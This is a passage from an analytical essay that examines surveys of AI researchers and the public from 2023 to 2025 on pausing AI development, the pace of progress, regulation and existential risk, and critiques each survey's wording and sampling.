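These very high figures come from a question that was much easier to agree with than the one about the pause. The pause would have stopped particular companies from doing particular work, whereas the framework had no stated contents, and few people would want to oppose ethics and safety. The question also didn't specify who would impose the framework, though "mandatory" suggests a government. And it concerned models in use, so a company could have followed the rule while training its next model at full speed. Zeng and colleagues concluded that opponents of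 the pause see such a framework as "the key to solving the problem", but the survey shows only that most of them favoured it, and they might have thought it necessary but not enough.

The sample is a bigger problem, because the report describes no list from which the team drew respondents. Without one, we can't calculate a response rate or know whom the 566 respondents represent. Zeng had publicly backed the pause, and people who followed his work may have been more likely to see the questionnaire. But most respondents were not pessimistic about the technology, since 86% expected large models to have a positive effect on society. The survey is good evidence that some Chinese AI workers supported a pause and that many more accepted compulsory rules, but not of the exact proportions in the Chinese AI industry.

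### The US public's answer

On 3 April, while Zeng's questionnaire was open, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause. Sixty-nine percent supported it (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it, and 18% were not sure.

The wording of YouGov's question encouraged support for a pause, so the poll doesn't establish that the public wanted one and experts did not. The question began by telling respondents, including any who had never thought about the issue, that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It included nothing from the letter's critics. It then asked about a pause on "some kinds of AI development", which is vaguer than the letter's proposal and easier to accept.

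The YouGov poll also didn't let respondents say that a pause wouldn't work, an answer that 30% of Zeng's sample chose. Among respondents who were either for or against a pause, support was 84% in the YouGov poll and 52% in Zeng's survey. The gap is still large, but some of the original difference came from the answers offered.

A second US poll suggests that the wording mattered too. Rethink Priorities, a research institute, repeated the question with "some" technology leaders in place of "more than 1,000" and included FLI's letter. It estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed one, according to *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, an article from the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank. The two organizations also sampled and analysed their data separately, so wording may not account for the whole 18-point difference. Even 51% is well above the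 33% in Zeng's survey.

### Safety specialists and the conditional pause

Schuett and colleagues ran their survey of 50 safety practices between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They did not ask about FLI's six-month pause, but they included a statement that companies aiming to build AGI should "pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected".

Respondents gave this an average of 1.6 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Those from the AGI companies, who would have to do the pausing, averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, although the company respondents supported the 50 practices more strongly overall. The difference in support for pausing was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 25 people.

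Much of the support probably comes from the word "sufficiently". Almost anybody would agree to stop if a capability were dangerous enough, but people disagree about where that point lies. Someone who would stop only for a model that had already helped to build a weapon could agree strongly, and so could someone who thought GPT-4 was past the limit. The statement also did not specify who would decide or how long the pause would last. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unclear what a company should do after finding such a capability, and whether several companies could pause together. Participants at a workshop they held during the survey mentioned obstacles including the incentive to race and the risk that cooperation between rivals would break competition law.

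Support was lower for statements that involved a government or the pace of development. The statement that companies should register large training runs with a government body averaged 1.1, and the statement that they should increase computing power for their largest runs only gradually averaged 1.2. Both scores are positive, but respondents more strongly supported stopping in a hypothetical emergency than giving a government advance notice of ordinary work.

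On average across the 50 statements, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. These averages do not show how many respondents endorsed the whole list. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, and expected less agreement if they had specified how companies should carry out each practice.

The survey's results also can't be generalized to all AI researchers, because Schuett and colleagues used a *purposive sample*: they picked respondents deliberately, not at random. They first chose kinds of organization, then particular organizations, then people inside them, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. They considered people's expertise and whether they were likely to be available and willing. This is a sensible way to find out which practices informed people consider useful, but it mostly selects people who took the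 risks seriously enough to make a career of them.

Thirty-three of the 51 respondents let Schuett and colleagues name them, and at least six of those, including Stuart Russell and two DeepMind researchers, are also on FLI's list of prominent signatories. A random sample of AI researchers would be very unlikely to contain so many prominent signatories. Schuett and colleagues also thought their own list of experts probably favoured people they already knew. A larger sample chosen in the same way would have the same bias.

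### US computer science professors on who should regulate

By the summer, pollsters were asking experts less about stopping AI and more about who should control it. The news site Axios, the polling company Generation Lab and Syracuse University surveyed 213 computer science professors at 65 of the top 100 US programmes between mid-July and 6 August 2023. Generation Lab (2023) called this a "representative sample". According to its *AI Expert Survey*, the company contacts people who fit the study from its own database of university staff and pays those who complete it. That is better than waiting for volunteers, but the company did not publish a response rate. The survey covered computer science professors in general, so many of them may have worked on databases or networks rather than AI.

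Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) reported that the professors most often chose "regulation" as what would move AI in a positive direction. Their preferred regulators were as follows, with the last two answers taken from Loughlin's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* (2023).

| Who should regulate AI? | Share |
|---|---|
| A new federal agency, or "Department of AI" | 37% |
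| A global organization or treaty | 22% |
| Congress | 16% |
| The White House | 4% |
| The private sector | 3% |
| AI cannot be regulated | about 14% |
| AI should not be regulated | 3% |

Axios combined the last two rows and reported that one in six thought AI "shouldn't or can't be regulated". Only 3% rejected regulation in principle, and nearly all of the one in six chose "can't". Those who chose "can't" may have wanted rules but doubted that rules would work, like the Chinese respondents who thought a pause would be ineffective.

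Altogether 79% chose some public body. A year earlier, only 41% of the language researchers in the 2022 metasurvey had agreed that governments should regulate their field. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may well have changed minds, but the questions were very different. The language researchers said *whether* governments should regulate language systems, while the professors chose *who* should regulate AI as a whole, and most of the options assumed that somebody should. The professors' poll is therefore weak evidence of a change in opinion, although it makes it hard to argue that most US computer scientists opposed regulation in 2023.

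They agreed much less about what the rules should contain. When the pollsters offered specific approaches, such as legal liability or requiring a human to be involved in decisions, none got more than 16%. The professors were also divided on whether humans would lose control of AI, the danger FLI had emphasized. About one in five said AI would "definitely" stay under human control, and the rest were split between those who thought it probably would and those who thought it probably or definitely would not.

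The same organizations polled 216 professors at the end of October. In Axios' *Expert survey* (2023), 56% said that AI company leaders were being disingenuous when they called for regulation. Some critics suspected those leaders of wanting rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. When the professors were asked to choose one priority for regulation, 34% picked misinformation and 20% national security. 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up, so many of them evidently wanted both regulation and continued development. More than half also favoured or leaned towards a national stockpile of AI chips to prevent shortages, which suggests that they didn't want to slow AI down.

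## The October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI authors: faster or slower progress

In October 2023, about six months after the open letter, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, more than any previous survey had reached. Most of the questions came from earlier rounds, but a new one was about the pace of AI progress. Of the respondents, 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. These answers reflect opinion in 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release. Later surveys had more direct questions about halts and regulation.

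### How AI Impacts ran the survey

The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

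The team first tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered $50 to one random group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the team then offered everyone $50 or an equal donation to charity. The survey took about 16 minutes.

To keep the survey short, the team gave each respondent a random selection of the questions. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and 675 people, about a quarter, answered the one about pace. Because this group was random, its opinions should be close to those of all respondents, with some extra uncertainty from the smaller sample. The team also gave different versions of some questions to different random groups. Neither step corrects for differences between the people who took the survey and the 85% who didn't.

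### The question about pace

The survey team asked respondents which rate of "global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the percentages below.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share | People |
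|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 31 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 193 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 174 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 147 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 101 |

The numbers of people are back-calculated. They add up to 646, not 675, because 29 people answered "other". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues excluded those answers, as they explain in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

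A journalist could write several accurate headlines from this table.

| Possible headline | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Most AI researchers don't want a slowdown | Current speed, somewhat faster, much faster | 65% |
| Most AI researchers don't want AI to speed up | Much slower, somewhat slower, current speed | 62% |
| "Somewhat slower" is AI researchers' most popular choice | Somewhat slower | 30% |
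| More AI researchers want faster progress than slower | Both faster options against both slower ones | 38% to 35% |

The majority against a slowdown and the majority against acceleration both depend on counting the people who chose the current speed. "Somewhat slower" was the most common answer partly because nearly everyone who wanted slower progress chose it, while people who wanted faster progress divided more evenly between two options. If the only options had been "slower", "current speed" and "faster", "faster" might well have come first. But only 24 more people wanted faster progress than slower progress, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

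Grace and colleagues described the responses as "disagreement", which is a fair summary. The median respondent chose the current speed, and 80% chose the current speed, somewhat faster or somewhat slower. Fewer people wanted a large change, but three times as many wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower.

### Why this was not a vote on a pause

None of the five options was to stop. Someone who supported the six-month pause could reasonably have chosen "somewhat slower", because losing six months out of five years reduces progress by about a tenth. Someone who wanted an indefinite halt might have chosen "much slower" or "other". We can't tell from the results how many respondents held either view.

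The question also differs from most real proposals because respondents had to assume that all projects would change speed equally. This removes the objection that rivals would catch up, so Lena, the invented engineer who opposed a pause in her own country alone, could have answered "somewhat slower" without contradicting herself. But it also extends the slowdown to all of AI, including medical software and translation, so a respondent who wanted to restrain only the largest training runs might have preferred the current speed. These effects push the result in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is stronger.

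Respondents also chose the future that would make them most hopeful, which is different from supporting a policy to bring it about. Someone could hope for slower progress but oppose enforcing a slowdown, or be happy with the current speed and still want licences or audits. AI Impacts reports no question about regulation in this survey, so the results give no direct evidence of respondents' views on binding rules.

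Even "current speed" is ambiguous. Grace and colleagues report that 60% of respondents said their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. Someone who chose the current speed might have wanted progress to continue at its 2023 rate or to keep accelerating. If progress had sped up a few years later, a person who meant the 2023 rate could have wanted a slowdown without changing their mind.

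### Safety research and extreme outcomes

Respondents agreed much more about safety research. Of 1,329 respondents, 36% said society should give it more priority than it had, and 34% said much more. The 70% total was about the same as in 2022. Half of the respondents saw an additional example of safety research, methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models, but seeing it made no detectable difference to their answers.

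Many respondents who wanted more safety research did not want AI progress to slow down. Since 70% wanted more safety research and 65% preferred the current speed or faster, at least 35% must have wanted both, assuming the random groups who answered the two questions had similar views.

The survey's best-known results are about catastrophe. The team asked respondents to suppose that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the average was 9%. Thirty-eight percent gave it at least 10%.

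Near the end of the survey, respondents also estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each saw one of three versions of the question.

| Source of the catastrophe | People | Median | Average | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
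| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet respondents gave it a higher probability on average, perhaps because the wording brought a particular danger to mind. The difference between the medians exaggerates how much the answers differed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half.

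News coverage, such as Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, focused on these numbers. The question about pace received less attention. Even AI Impacts, in its own summary of six interesting results, mentioned the question only as one that readers could look up in the paper.

### A 5% risk and no slowdown

Fifty-eight percent of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 65% of those who answered the question about pace preferred AI to progress at its current speed or faster. If those who answered the pace question were typical, at least 23% of respondents held both views, which seems strange.

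The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI Impacts Survey* that the combination makes sense only for people who think the dangerous systems are far away. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, while the pace question covered only the years to 2028. Someone who accepts that forecast might want to continue for now and slow down later. Other answers fit this explanation. According to AI Impacts, 86% thought Stuart Russell's argument about AI systems with incomplete goals pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 31% thought the problem was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

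This defence depends on the forecasts being accurate. The same respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, within the five years. Their 50% date was 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey, so the forecast had moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. A researcher who chose the current speed because the danger seemed decades away would have good reason to reconsider if the date moved that fast again.

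Another possible reason, besides distance, is that the choice of speed depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% whatever the speed has no safety reason to slow down, while one who puts it at 2% but thinks slower progress would halve it has a strong reason. AI Impacts didn't ask how the risk depends on speed, so we can't tell how many respondents thought like either researcher.

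Expected benefits could also explain the preference. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and on average they gave an "extremely good" outcome a 23% chance. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may see every year of delay as a loss. But a slowdown would only postpone most of those benefits, while extinction would end them permanently, so this argument is stronger for people who care more about the next few decades than the distant future. The pace question was about "humanity's future", which should have made respondents consider both periods.

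A 5% risk and a preference for speed can be consistent, but some respondents probably never compared the two answers, and the survey can't establish how many had considered them together. Answers to other questions were inconsistent too. Respondents asked when machines could do every *task* gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked about every *occupation* gave a 50% chance only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

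### The dispute over the survey's method

Critics say AI Impacts' choice of questions encouraged alarming answers. Dietterich, the former AAAI president who declined to take part, told Scientific American that many questions came from an "existential-risk perspective". He also objected that some made respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction did not specify a mechanism, and thought such vague speculation distracted people from more urgent problems.

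Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it was worth finding out whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, though not to the exclusion of everything else. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other more familiar risks before seeing any mention of extinction. Dietterich's objection about assumptions also can't explain the whole result, because the question about "future AI advances" had the same 5% median without requiring respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence. However, those respondents had already answered a question that did require that assumption.

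Van Erven's complaint is harder to dismiss, because AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear what sort of catastrophe respondents had in mind, and that some wrote in disasters other than extinction. "Researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" is therefore a misleading summary, since the 5% also covers permanent disempowerment and perhaps other very bad outcomes.

Some critics pointed to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has also received money from several supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any funder. She also thinks it would make no sense to spend about $100,000 on payments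 that reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of deliberate distortion, but people who worry about extinction may still tend to write more questions about it.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized the survey for not sampling from the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, would be more likely to respond. The team's comparison of 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't taken part supported her suspicion. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general. But this seems to have had little effect on the catastrophe figures. Fifty-nine percent of those highly cited respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents.

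The most serious criticism is that worried people were more willing to take part. AI Impacts published a detailed reply in October 2025. Ninety-five percent of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%. The median is also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and these people are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about them.

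This is good evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not create the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the averages, or about the share who gave at least 10%, because a small group with very high estimates can raise both without changing the median. The journal paper's appendix doesn't settle how much such a group's answers would differ from everyone else's. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, but in another, the median for people who had thought more was 5%. The tables contradict each other if they describe the same group.

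AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the survey in December 2024. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) covers only the forecasts of when AI would reach various abilities. It sets aside the questions about AI's overall impact and the preferred pace, so it doesn't address the charge of inflated risk. Adamczewski combined the forecasts for tasks and occupations and got a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, compared with the usual headline of 2047. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the survey, seven gave one of these forecasts, and six of those seven gave only the earlier date. His results are indirectly relevant to the pace question, because someone who expects full automation in 2073 has less reason to want a slowdown before 2028.

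AI Impacts' replies are mostly about extinction, and bias could have affected the answers on pace differently. During the 2024 round, the team asked people who didn't want to take part why. Only twelve answered, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down. AI Impacts takes this as a hint that perhaps 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions. If that was also true in 2023, and all of those people would have chosen the current speed or faster, the true share in favour of slower progress would be about 32% instead of 35%.

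Bias of that kind would make the majority against a slowdown larger. That majority could really be a minority only if the survey had missed many people who wanted slower progress. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but they might favour either faster or slower progress. Researchers at the ethics conferences that Mitchell named might be more likely to favour a slowdown, because they think AI is already doing harm.

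## Surveys of 2024 and 2025: views on a halt and on regulation

AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 how fast AI should progress, but didn't offer stopping as an answer. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, four other teams asked AI researchers questions closer to the policy debate. In one survey, about 70% opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it. In another, twice as many US experts worried that their government would regulate AI too little as too much. Many researchers seem to have wanted more rules but no halt, though the wording of the questions probably made this combination look more common than it was.

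### A halt to AGI research

In summer 2024, Francesca Rossi, then president of AAAI, assembled 24 experienced researchers to write a report on where AI research was heading. She announced the report at AAAI's conference the following year, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The panelists had very different attitudes to the risks. Stuart Russell had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, while Thomas Dietterich had objected to AI Impacts' focus on existential risk. The report's chapter on ethics and safety nevertheless calls it "morally wrong" to build AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity.

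Rossi also wanted the opinion of the whole AAAI community, so the association's staff surveyed it on the report's 17 topics. Most of the 475 respondents were academics; 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. AAAI gives no response rate in its description of the survey, so nonresponse bias is impossible to estimate.

About 70% of respondents to AAAI's survey opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there was a way to fully control such systems, and 82% wanted AGI developed by private companies to be publicly controlled, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a larger survey, quotes AAAI's report as finding that 77% prioritized "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing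 AGI, while 23% chose AGI.

These percentages probably describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose AI with a physical body, such as robots. The percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are consistent with a group of 160, about a third of the total. If the share who answered the AGI questions was also in this range, they numbered about 150 to 260, and the 70% who opposed a halt numbered roughly 100 to 180. Those who answered the AGI questions may also have been unusually interested in AGI, whether as enthusiasts or as critics. AAAI warns of this kind of self-selection in its chapter on robots.

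Most opponents of the halt put acceptable risk ahead of achieving AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of respondents held both views, which is about two-thirds of all the opponents. Many may also have thought there was nothing urgent to stop. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of AAAI's respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

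Some opponents of a halt may have liked the idea but doubted that it could work. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* says the majority either did not support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one, but gives no separate figures for the two groups. In Yi Zeng's Chinese survey, the two groups were almost equal in size.

The meaning of the 82% figure depends on the word "public". The Decoder writes of public control, while other accounts of the same result describe public *ownership*, which is a much bigger step. Governments control privately owned nuclear power stations through licences and inspections, and a respondent could want the same for AGI. Public ownership would require governments to take AGI from the company that built it, or buy it. Either way, the question was about a system that did not exist and that most respondents did not expect current methods to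 produce, so it was easy to support a drastic measure. The answers also don't show what respondents wanted governments to do about the models of 2024.

### How the word "fully" may have affected the answers

Nobody fully controls an airliner or a large piece of software, if full control means that nothing unexpected ever happens. A respondent who read the proposal this strictly would have expected the halt to last forever. That person might have accepted a halt until developers could show that a system would obey a shutdown command, or until an independent body had approved their tests, but would still have counted among the 70%.

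A second problem with "fully" is that the halt might prevent anybody from meeting the condition for ending it. Someone who thinks researchers will learn to control very capable AI only by studying increasingly capable systems would expect a halt to AGI research to block the work needed to lift it. Researchers might be able to meet a lower standard with the systems they already have.

Safety specialists had strongly supported Schuett and colleagues' 2023 statement about pausing if developers detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Each respondent could decide what counted as dangerous enough to stop. The word "fully" instead set the highest possible threshold for restarting. The samples differed too much for wording to explain the whole gap between the results, but the same person could have given both answers.

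Journalists' paraphrases can hide this. The Decoder describes the proposal as a pause until safety mechanisms are in place, which is much less demanding than full control. An engineer who thinks tests, monitoring and an off switch would be enough could have supported a pause on those terms. Readers of the article could easily conclude that 70% of AI researchers had rejected a modest precaution.

The word "fully" might also have won some support from people who were frightened by anything less than full control of AGI. The word "research" may have put off more people than "fully" did. Most of AAAI's sample were academics, and a ban on research aimed at AGI could have affected work in their own departments, unlike a pause on training the largest models.

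The 70% is therefore fairly good evidence that AAAI's respondents didn't want an open-ended halt to AGI research, but poor evidence of what they thought of a six-month pause or an international limit on the largest training runs.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Respondents were divided over whether anyone should create AI that could have experiences of its own, but a majority agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now against the risks of such systems.

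### How fast to develop AI, and when to build AGI

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), ran the largest of the four surveys. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, offered no payment, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

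This sampling frame is broader than a list of authors at machine learning conferences because it includes scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects. About three-quarters of the respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organizations. They worked in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), but the survey was only in English.

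Four in ten respondents disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

People could disagree with UCL's statement without wanting a slowdown. Even someone who chose "somewhat faster" in AI Impacts' 2023 survey could have disagreed with it. UCL's result is therefore consistent with that survey, in which slightly more people wanted faster progress than slower.

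The 29% is more informative because it sets a rough upper limit on support for developing AI at full speed. Even some of those respondents may have meant "as quickly as is safely possible".

Many people who disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible were positive about AI overall. Of all respondents, 54% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought them about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. At least 27% of respondents must therefore have disagreed with the fastest possible development while thinking the benefits at least matched the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who classed 41% of them as seeing both high risks and high benefits. People with mixed views might be the most likely to want AI to continue under stricter rules, though neither team asked about that directly.

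In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of respondents thought AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This is a little surprising, because people who expect AGI to arrive have more reason to worry about it than people who think it is a fantasy. They were also more likely to name existential risk or loss of control as their main worry, but few did (5%, compared with 1%). Believing that AGI is inevitable can also make slowing it down seem pointless. The survey did not define AGI, so some respondents may have had in mind a useful assistant and others a machine that outperforms every human scientist.

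*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) did define it, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (10%) replied. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and people from an AI safety fellowship programme. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship.

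Field asked when "we should build AGI" and offered four answers:

- never
- eventually, but not soon
- soon, but not as fast as possible
- as fast as possible

This was the only one of the four surveys to offer "never" as an answer on AGI. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Academics and people in industry were more divided, and Field found little consensus within any group. The paper mentions "36" industry professionals who preferred rapid development, but this must be a percentage, because the shares it gives for respondents' jobs fit a group of 86 people, only 14 of them in industry. The figure would then represent five people.

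Respondents who chose "Eventually, but not soon" could favor a slowdown, a long pause, or simply working on other things first. Neither Field's question nor AI Impacts' question about pace covered whether anyone should enforce the respondent's choice.

### Too little regulation or too much

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at the Pew Research Center asked experts and the public the same question about regulation. Pew is a US polling organization that takes no positions on policy. To find experts, it listed everyone who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and kept those who appeared to live in the United States. Expert respondents had to confirm that they lived there and that their work or research related to AI.

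The conferences included NeurIPS and AAAI. Two others were on AI and ethics, so Pew reached some of the researchers whom Margaret Mitchell had criticized AI Impacts for leaving out. Several were business or government events, such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. Pew's experts were therefore not all practitioners. For example, a bank manager who had given a talk about chatbots could qualify.

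Pew emailed 7,933 people, and 1,013 of them (about 13%) completed the survey between 14 August and 31 October 2024. The first invitations drew very few responses, so Pew waited until the autumn term, offered a $25 gift card after testing it on 400 people, and rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic more. The new invitation may have attracted people with strong opinions about AI, a problem that AI Impacts had tried to avoid by revealing little about its questions. Pew did not weight the answers, because nobody has reliable figures on the makeup of the AI expert population.

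Both groups said whether they were more concerned that the US government would "go too far" in regulating the use of AI or "not go far enough". The public's answers came from a nationally representative sample of 5,410 adults surveyed in August 2024.

| Greater concern about the US government | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| It will not go far enough | 56% | 58% |
| It will go too far | 28% | 21% |
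| Not sure | 16% | 21% |

*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the study, swaps the two "not sure" shares. The table uses the full results instead.

The two groups gave similar answers even though they felt very differently about AI. Fifty-six percent of experts expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. At least 41% of the experts therefore feared too little regulation without being more concerned than excited about AI, so the wish for stricter rules evidently did not come only from pessimism.

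Pew's question measures fear of weak regulation, which differs slightly from support for strong regulation. Respondents had to compare what they wanted with what they expected the government to do. An engineer who wanted only a duty to report accidents, but expected Congress to pass nothing, would have answered "not go far enough". So would someone who wanted licences for every large model. If the government had then passed a strict law, the engineer might have changed their answer without changing their view of what the rules should be.

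Like Zeng's, the question was about the *use* of AI, not training it. Every expert had answered by the end of October 2024, before the presidential election and the change of administration. McClain and colleagues did not ask about a pause.

Fifty-three percent of experts had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Distrust of companies was much more common among experts at universities (60%) than in private business (39%), but the two groups had similar views of the government. Their low confidence in the government matches the low trust that machine learning researchers had in the US government in 2019. Experts who trust neither the government nor companies may still fear weak regulation because they see government control as the lesser evil.

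Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts. One, who worked at a nonprofit, felt "on both sides of this". This expert wanted limited regulation so that the country could compete, but thought having no guardrails would be "wild".

Sixty-one percent of AAAI's respondents (97 people, if 160 answered) chose regulation as a key strategy for dealing with AI's ethical and safety problems. More chose education (74%) and technical research (72%). Respondents could choose several answers, so choosing regulation didn't mean preferring it to the others. In written comments, some asked for legal accountability and enforceable safety standards. Others thought regulation was ineffective because people already ignored existing standards.

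AAAI's survey is the only one of the four with questions about both a halt and regulation. As in Zeng's 2023 survey, support was higher for regulation than for a halt. The comparison has the same weakness as in Zeng's survey, because unspecified regulation was much easier to agree with than a halt. AAAI's two questions may also have had different respondents.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked what data AI companies should be allowed to use to train their models, though they did not ask whether AI needed more regulation. Only a quarter of respondents would have let companies use any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted some restriction, such as a way for creators to opt out. The strictest option would require companies to get explicit permission from the original creator, and 47% of academics and 43% of people in industry chose it.

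Such a permission rule could seriously restrict how companies train large models, since they rely on huge amounts of internet text. Many of the researchers who chose it were probably thinking about fairness to writers and artists, and may not have wanted to slow AI down. Still, close to half of these researchers would accept a burdensome rule on development itself, and industry respondents were almost as willing as academics. Two-thirds of all respondents also agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, though "responsible" could mean legal liability or only a moral duty.

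Most of UCL's respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which could make some kinds of regulation harder because no authority can withdraw every copy of a model that anyone could download. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "open source", and some respondents may have cared more about access for university researchers, or about limiting the power of large companies. A majority also thought the technology industry had too much influence over the priorities of AI research.

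### What researchers worry about

UCL's team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. One researcher, Ananya Karanam, first sorted a tenth of the answers into categories. The team discussed and refined the categories, then coded all 3,718 answers, giving each up to three labels.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
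| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Regulation (too little, too much or badly designed) | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| Progress slowing down | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure for existential risk as a correction to the attention the subject gets in the media and in policy. The figure is good evidence that extinction was not a leading concern for most AI researchers in 2024. But it doesn't contradict the 5% median probability of an extremely bad outcome in AI Impacts' survey. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can reasonably worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

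The 3% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more people were worried about the control of future advanced AI. Combining existential risk with alignment and control, advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety brings the total to as much as 12%. The true share is probably a little lower, since some answers had more than one of these labels. Even 12% is a small minority, but it would be larger than any single category in the table.

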